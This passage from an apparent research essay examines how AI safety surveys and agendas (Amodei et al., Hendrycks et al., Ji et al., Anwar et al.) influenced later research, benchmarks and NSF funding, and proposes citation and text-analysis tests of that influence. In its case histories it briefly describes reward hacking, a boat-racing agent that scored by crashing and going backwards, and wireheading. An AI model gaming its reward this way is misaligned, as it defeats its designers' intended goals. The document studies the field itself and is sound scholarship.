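where $\beta_t$ is the weight of each word in the topic in year $t$, $x_d$ describes how paper $d$ used the topic's words that year, and $\ell_d$ is the paper's influence. A paper gets a high $\ell_d$ if the topic's later vocabulary moved towards its own. Gerrish and Blei found that these scores correlated with citation counts in three large collections, although the model had no access to citations.

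For alignment, such a model could detect the term "forward alignment" spreading through papers that never cite Ji and colleagues, including work by people who learned the term from a colleague or a lecture. It could also show that a much-cited survey had no detectable effect on the field's language.

A longitudinal study can't establish that a survey caused a change in a field's vocabulary. Survey authors try to describe where a field is heading, so they may adopt words that were about to become common anyway. Revisions make this problem worse, because analysing the latest text of the Ji survey under its original date would make later additions look like predictions. Researchers would need to use the first version.

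Another kind of text model divides the credit for a paper's content among its references. *Topic Models Conditioned on Arbitrary Features with Dirichlet-multinomial Regression* (2012) describes one in which every word in a paper comes from a topic in one of the works it cites. A survey that accounts for a fifth of the words presumably influenced the paper more than one that accounts for a hundredth. This could distinguish heavy use from a passing mention, but it misses readers who didn't cite the survey. It might also credit a broad survey for ideas that came from the original papers, because the survey discusses the same topics.

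### A test for alignment surveys

Nobody appears to have applied the 2021 network method, the disruption index or a text-based influence model to alignment surveys. The 2026 study of three machine learning conferences mentions citation network analysis as possible future work, and its published list of 2,328 safety papers would be a good start. The test would also need citation links from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, and each paper's full text and first posting date from arXiv.

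It would have to distinguish the two explanations by what they predict.

| What to measure | If the survey is a convenient substitute | If the survey changes research direction |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the older papers it covers | Fall for most, rise for a few | Rise for work on problems it calls neglected |
| New papers on the problems it covers | Grow as fast as papers on similar problems | Grow faster, after a delay |
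| Its distinctive terms | Appear mostly in introductions | Appear in methods and results, even without a citation |

The number of new papers on each problem is the most important measure in the table because it's the only one that directly concerns what people work on. The best list to study is the set of research questions that Anwar and colleagues published in April 2024. For comparison, researchers could search the "future work" sections of other papers from early 2024 for open questions that aren't on the list. They would pair each listed question with an unlisted one similar in topic, number of earlier papers and recent growth. People who don't know which questions were on the list would then judge which later papers address each one.

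The estimated effect is the growth in papers on listed questions divided by the growth for their matches:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{N_{\text{listed, after}} \,/\, N_{\text{listed, before}}}{N_{\text{matched, after}} \,/\, N_{\text{matched, before}}}$$

If papers on the listed questions rose from 20 to 120 and papers on the matched ones from 20 to 100, the effect would be $6/5$, meaning the listed questions' growth factor was 20% higher. Counting only the listed questions would give a sixfold increase, most of which would have come from the boom in safety research.

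Work on a paper posted in May 2024 almost certainly began before the list appeared, so a jump in that month would suggest that Anwar and colleagues had chosen questions people were already working on. An increase six months or a year after the list appeared would be more believable as an effect of the list, especially if it remained after removing papers by Anwar and colleagues and was larger among papers that cite the list.

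The Ji survey would suit a test of substitution. arXiv keeps every version, so researchers can see when each reference first entered the bibliography. They could compare papers in the first version with similar papers that Ji and colleagues added later, during the months when only the first group was in the survey. If inclusion reduces a paper's citations, the first group should gain fewer citations than the second during those months, and the second group's citations should slow after it is added. The Casper, Shen and Hendrycks surveys came out in the same few months and probably cite many of the same papers, so the analysis would have to record when each paper first appeared in any of these surveys.

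The older surveys are poor candidates for a longitudinal study because the three conferences accepted too few safety papers in 2019 to reveal any change after the Everitt survey.

A sample of 200 pairs of questions might be large enough. If the growth rates of different questions typically vary by a factor of about 2.7, the 95% confidence interval would extend a factor of about 1.2 above and below the estimate, so a 50% effect would be clear and a 20% effect would be borderline. With only the paper's 18 broad challenges and 18 matches, the factor would be about 1.9, and even a 50% effect could be due to chance. The real intervals would be wider in both cases, because many questions will have attracted no papers and some papers will answer several questions.

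## Case histories: from survey to later research and funding

Until somebody runs such a test, the best evidence of a particular survey's influence is the record of what people did after it appeared. Four papers are worth following: the agendas by Amodei et al. and Hendrycks et al., the survey by Ji et al., and the paper by Anwar et al. For each, we need to know what it proposed, who named it when taking up those proposals, whether that work had started before the paper appeared, and what its citation count would have led us to expect.

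I grade a link to later work as documented if the later work names the paper or someone involved confirms the connection. A link is plausible if the dates, subject or wording fit but nothing firmer supports it, and absent if there is no sign of it so far.

### Five problems from 2016

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by cause. A designer can give a system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. A designer may also know the right objective but lack the time or money to check the system against it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Even with a correct objective, a system can do harm while it is still learning (safe exploration) or when conditions differ from its training (distributional shift).

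Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature, while reward hacking and side effects had much less. If the agenda opened up new research, the effect should therefore be clearest for reward hacking and side effects.

Some of the work had started before the agenda came out. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that many of the problems weren't new and that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing systems that learn by trial and error.

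The clearest case of uptake is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, which presents eight kinds of small grid environment, each designed to expose one safety problem. Four match problems on the 2016 list: side effects, reward hacking (called "reward gaming"), safe exploration and distributional shift. The researchers scored each agent on a measure of safe behaviour that the agent couldn't see. Neither of the two standard learning methods they tested solved the environments satisfactorily.

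"AI Safety Gridworlds" cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the link is documented, but DeepMind might well have built something similar anyway. Four of the eight problems in Gridworlds aren't on the 2016 list. One of them, how to interrupt an agent safely, was the subject of a 2016 paper co-written by Laurent Orseau, who also worked on Gridworlds.

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Simulated robots have to reach a goal, push a box or press a button while avoiding hazards. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separates reward from a cost that the robot incurs for unsafe events. The task is to find the behaviour $\pi$ that solves

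$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the highest cost the designer will accept.

This link is also documented, but Dario Amodei is one of the Safety Gym paper's three authors. The paper is mainly evidence that he kept working on a problem he had listed himself, which already had a large literature.

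The case for a change of direction is better for side effects, because the agenda offered rough solutions that other people could test. The simplest is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings. If the robot started in state $s_0$ and is now in state $s_i$, it receives

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0)$$

where $d$ now measures how different two states are and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would resist every change, including changes made by other people. A better version compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had stayed passive. But suddenly doing nothing can also be harmful, for example while carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how $d$ treats things like a spinning fan, which could count as either constant or always changing.

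In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited three works on agents that avoid disturbing things of uncertain value, and a fourth on environments that produce varied side effects. The agenda set out by Amodei and colleagues plausibly encouraged this research, but it didn't start the subject, since they credit an earlier discussion of "low impact agents".

Work on reward hacking is harder to trace because people kept renaming the problem. Later in 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei published a well-known example from a boat-racing game. The software earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same example to illustrate "proxy gaming". A search for "reward hacking" would miss both that passage and the Gridworlds environment.

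The idea is older than these names. Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. Hendrycks and colleagues connect proxy gaming with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

None of this would show in the agenda's citation count, which treats Gridworlds like any passing mention.

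### Real accidents and the 2016 list

A popular list of problems can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. They concluded that the vocabulary covers a range of cases but neglects the people and organisations around an AI system.

The case studies for safe exploration are two fatal car crashes. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but didn't, and investigators named overreliance on automation as a key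 cause. Both companies already had a way to supervise or interrupt the car, which someone working from the technical literature might have recommended, but nobody used it.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a privacy lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve Netflix's recommendations. They argue that some harms come from a company's decision about whose interests matter, so those harms can't be attributed to an agent's actions. They also include harms from building AI systems, such as exploiting poorly paid data labellers.

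Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which a Houston cancer centre spent 62 million dollars over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Amodei and colleagues looked for ways to train systems safely with limited feedback, whereas Raji and Dobbe suggest accepting that machine learning is unsuitable for some tasks.

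The crashes are the best part of Raji and Dobbe's argument, because they show that a safety feature can work as designed and still fail in use. The Netflix case is less convincing as a criticism of the agenda. Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to accidents, meaning harm the designer didn't intend, and said they supported separate work on privacy, fairness and policy. Raji and Dobbe also picked a handful of incidents to fit the problems, so their cases can't show how often accidents have organisational rather than technical causes.

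Some papers have also cited the criticism itself. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the study that chose four "canonical" papers, cites it to argue that many harms result from basic design choices. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list it directly after the agenda in their references. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later applied a similar approach to the International AI Safety Report.

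Raji and Dobbe's paper is also evidence of the agenda's influence. They organised their analysis under the agenda's headings to show where its classification falls short, which is a much more substantial use than most citations of surveys.

### From a roadmap to a funding call

Hendrycks and colleagues presented "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) as a revised and expanded collection of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The link is documented, but John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2021 paper added problems with large pretrained models, such as capabilities that emerge unexpectedly. It also added systemic safety, the use of machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, including cyberattacks and poor decisions by leaders.

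Hendrycks explained the paper's aim in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He and his co-authors wrote for machine learning researchers, and he wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. To avoid putting readers off, they didn't use the term "AGI" and mostly left existential risk implicit. He hoped interesting problems and prestige, rather than philosophical arguments, would attract people.

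A later forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote covers many of the same areas in terms of existential risk. It gives the same reason for the difference, that much of the academic audience wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

Safety papers made up 8.3% of papers in the latest year of the 2026 conference study, well short of a third, although the study's definition leaves out some of the robustness research that Hendrycks would count. The growth since 2021 can't be credited to one paper, because ChatGPT was released in the same period.

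Much of the work on the agenda's list was already under way. Hendrycks was first author of at least nine of the papers it cites, on subjects such as robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics. He was partly inviting others to join his own research programme.

He also used the four areas in teaching. The Center for AI Safety, which he co-founded, offers an online course called *Introduction to ML Safety* that covers much of the same material. A 2022 workshop at NeurIPS called for papers on the four areas and offered prizes. These links are documented, but they show an author promoting his own framework more than other people choosing it.

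The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is a more independent test. Its introduction and programme description don't cite the agenda, but their wording is very similar to the agenda's.

| Hendrycks and colleagues, September 2021 | NSF call, February 2023 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning systems are "rapidly increasing in size" and "acquiring new capabilities" | AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" |
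| The field should look beyond "accuracy, speed, and scalability" | Safety takes more than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |
| Systems are "trained and tested pointwise" | Systems are "evaluated pointwise" |
| "Competent errors", in which an agent skilfully does the wrong thing | "Competently achieving unintended objectives" |

This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who helped write the call had probably read the agenda, or one of the agenda's authors was involved in the call. Two of the organisations behind the call, NSF and Open Philanthropy, had supported Hendrycks's work on the agenda with fellowships. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, also helped pay for the programme.

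According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, NSF announced the call after a year of negotiation. Talks therefore probably began about five months after the agenda appeared. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

NSF took up only part of the agenda. It asked for systems that withstand extreme events, ways to detect anomalous behaviour, and methods of inspecting a model's internal logic. But it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which is half of the agenda's section on robustness. The call includes nothing comparable to the agenda's proposals on learning human values, and no request for machine learning tools to improve cybersecurity or political decisions.

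NSF also added its own requirement that every project define safety precisely and provide rigorous evidence, through mathematical proof or careful testing, that its system achieved it. This requirement is closer to traditional engineering than to much of the agenda.

NSF wouldn't fund work that improved safety mainly by making systems better at standard tasks, an exclusion that matches a concern Hendrycks often raised. In the later forum post, he and his co-author assessed every research area for this problem, which they called "capabilities externalities".

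NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects. They include work on detecting unfamiliar data, monitoring robots, and testing self-driving cars in rare but realistic situations. Three have "reinforcement learning" in their titles, and one is called "Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems". "Distributional shift" is a term from the 2016 list. Only one project description mentions human values, and none concerns cybersecurity or forecasting.

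It is highly plausible that the agenda influenced the text of the call, but less certain that it influenced what the eleven teams study. Raji and Dobbe's examples of existing safety work include papers from control theory and formal methods published in 2016 and 2018, and several of the funded projects belong to those fields. Some teams may have found a new source of money for research they already wanted to do. Open Philanthropy couldn't steer the money toward projects closer to the agenda, because it could only observe the review process while NSF made the award decisions.

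*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report by researchers funded through the programme, proposes another research agenda. One of its questions is how to defend systems against attacks, a subject NSF had excluded from the call. The funding seems to have helped create a group that now sets its own priorities.

Citation data would have given no hint of any of this, because even an accurate count would probably omit a funding call.

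### Four principles and a pair of categories

Ji and colleagues proposed four principles for aligned systems. A system should be robust enough to work reliably in unusual conditions, interpretable enough for people to understand its reasoning, controllable enough for people to direct and stop it, and ethical in its behaviour. The survey also divided the field into forward and backward alignment.

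The uptake of forward and backward alignment is documented in the two papers described earlier that rely on these categories.

There is less evidence that the four principles influenced later work. *Toward a Theory of Value* mentions them briefly, alongside another well-known list (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness). I found no course, technical standard or funding programme organised by the four principles, so I grade those links as absent. But much of the survey's team works at Peking University, and I could easily have missed uses of the survey in Chinese teaching or policy.

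The principles are also difficult to trace because none of them was new in 2023. Robustness was the first area in the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, and researchers had long worked on interpretability. A course with units on both could have taken them from many sources. Only a document that used all four principles together would be good evidence of the survey's influence.

The other list has spread further, perhaps because it comes with materials that researchers can use. *Toward a Theory of Value* describes helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as values that many researchers adopt by default, and links such ready-made values to training datasets and benchmarks. A team adopts those three values automatically when it trains a model on a dataset built around them, but has to decide deliberately to adopt the four principles.

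### Eighteen challenges and later priority lists

The paper by Anwar and colleagues is harder to assess because several groups published priorities for safety research soon after it appeared. Three initiatives from 2025 are the obvious places to look for its influence:

- In the Singapore Consensus, an international group of researchers set out priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release.
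- Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, with about 40 million dollars available across 21 research areas.
- The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a funding programme, in July 2025.

UK AISI has since announced the Alignment Project's first 60 grants and raised its support for alignment research to £27 million in total.

All three links are plausible because the dates and subjects fit. The case is strongest for the Singapore Consensus, since Stephen Casper and Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents. But people with settled views about what matters will list similar problems in both documents, whether or not they consult the earlier one.

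Similar topics are weak evidence that a survey influenced later research or funding. Almost any list of open problems from 2025 would include interpretability, evaluation and resistance to attacks. The paper by Anwar and colleagues contains more than 200 questions about language models, so most grants in the field will resemble at least one of them.

One way to allow for this is to match the 60 British grants against both the Anwar paper and an older list, such as the 2021 agenda. Matches with questions that appear only in the Anwar paper would be more informative, but the best evidence would still be an application that cites the paper as the source of its question.

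Shared wording doesn't prove influence either. The UK institute describes alignment research as asking how to build AI that avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. Both "side effects" and "oversight" appear in the 2016 list, but they're ordinary words that an official could use without having heard of the list.

### How agendas compare with surveys

The table grades two things separately: whether later work took up a paper by name, and whether the paper changed what people worked on.

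| Paper | Later work | Taken up by name | Changed what people worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | AI Safety Gridworlds | Documented | Plausible |
| Amodei and colleagues | Safety Gym | Documented, with a shared author | Plausible, but Amodei may have done the work anyway |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Course and workshop | Documented, through Hendrycks himself | Plausible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | NSF call and projects | Absent from the call's main text | Plausible, and more so for the call than for the projects |
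| Ji and colleagues | Two papers using its categories | Documented | Plausible, but the techniques studied were not new |
| Ji and colleagues | Courses, standards or funding calls | Absent | Absent |
| Anwar and colleagues | Three initiatives from 2025 | Plausible | Plausible |

No link has a documented effect on what people worked on, because the dated research plans that could establish one are rarely public.

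The agendas still had more influence on later work than the surveys, because people used them to build test environments and probably to write a funding call. The available citation counts suggest the opposite only because they include a mistaken zero for the 2021 agenda. The agendas may have had more influence partly because they give readers something to do. Researchers can test a penalty for side effects, for example, whereas a distinction between forward and backward alignment mainly helps people organise existing work.

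The comparison is unfair, though. The 2016 agenda came out more than seven years before the Ji survey. Researchers at leading AI organisations wrote it and could pursue their own suggestions there, and Hendrycks went on to run an organisation devoted to safety. A survey by people in the same positions might have had similar effects.

The categories of survey and research agenda overlap. Raji and Dobbe treat the Amodei paper as a taxonomy based on a review of 170 papers, so they arguably found the survey-like part of the agenda useful. Reclassifying the paper by Anwar and colleagues would hardly affect the comparison, because its links to later research and funding are plausible at best.

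### Four methods papers and no survey

The works credited with defining the field aren't necessarily surveys. In August 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value* took as its starting point four "canonical" papers that it calls highly influential in defining technical AI alignment, and all four are methods papers.

The choice of the four papers largely reflects the study's purpose, which was to learn what alignment researchers mean by human values and how they turn those values into something a machine can learn. The study started from 576 papers on value alignment that cited the four between 2016 and 2024, discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94 for close reading. A broad survey would have been a poor starting point because many of the papers that cite it concern robustness, security or governance.

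The study also set a threshold of 1,000 Google Scholar citations, which a survey from late 2023 had little time to reach. The most recent of the four chosen papers dates from 2022. The 2016 agenda is older than all four and very widely cited, so the threshold probably didn't exclude it. The study left it out because Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents and said little about what human values are.

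Neither reason fully explains the stronger claim that these four papers defined the field. That claim is the judgement of six people, and a team interested in robustness or catastrophic risk might have chosen different papers. The choice also affects the study's results. The study found that the literature relies heavily on preferences as a substitute for values, but that literature was collected by following citations to papers about learning from preferences. Starting from a survey might have produced a more varied sample.

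Still, the omission counts somewhat against surveys. The authors cited the Ji survey several times, yet when they needed works that had shaped how researchers build AI systems, they chose papers whose methods others had copied.

One of the four, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, is also connected to the 2016 agenda through its lead author, Paul Christiano, who had co-written the agenda a year earlier. Its method learns a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, so they don't have to evaluate everything the system does. This is a way to tackle scalable oversight, one of the agenda's five problems. The agenda may have helped prompt the work, or Christiano may have put the problem on the list because he was already trying to solve it.
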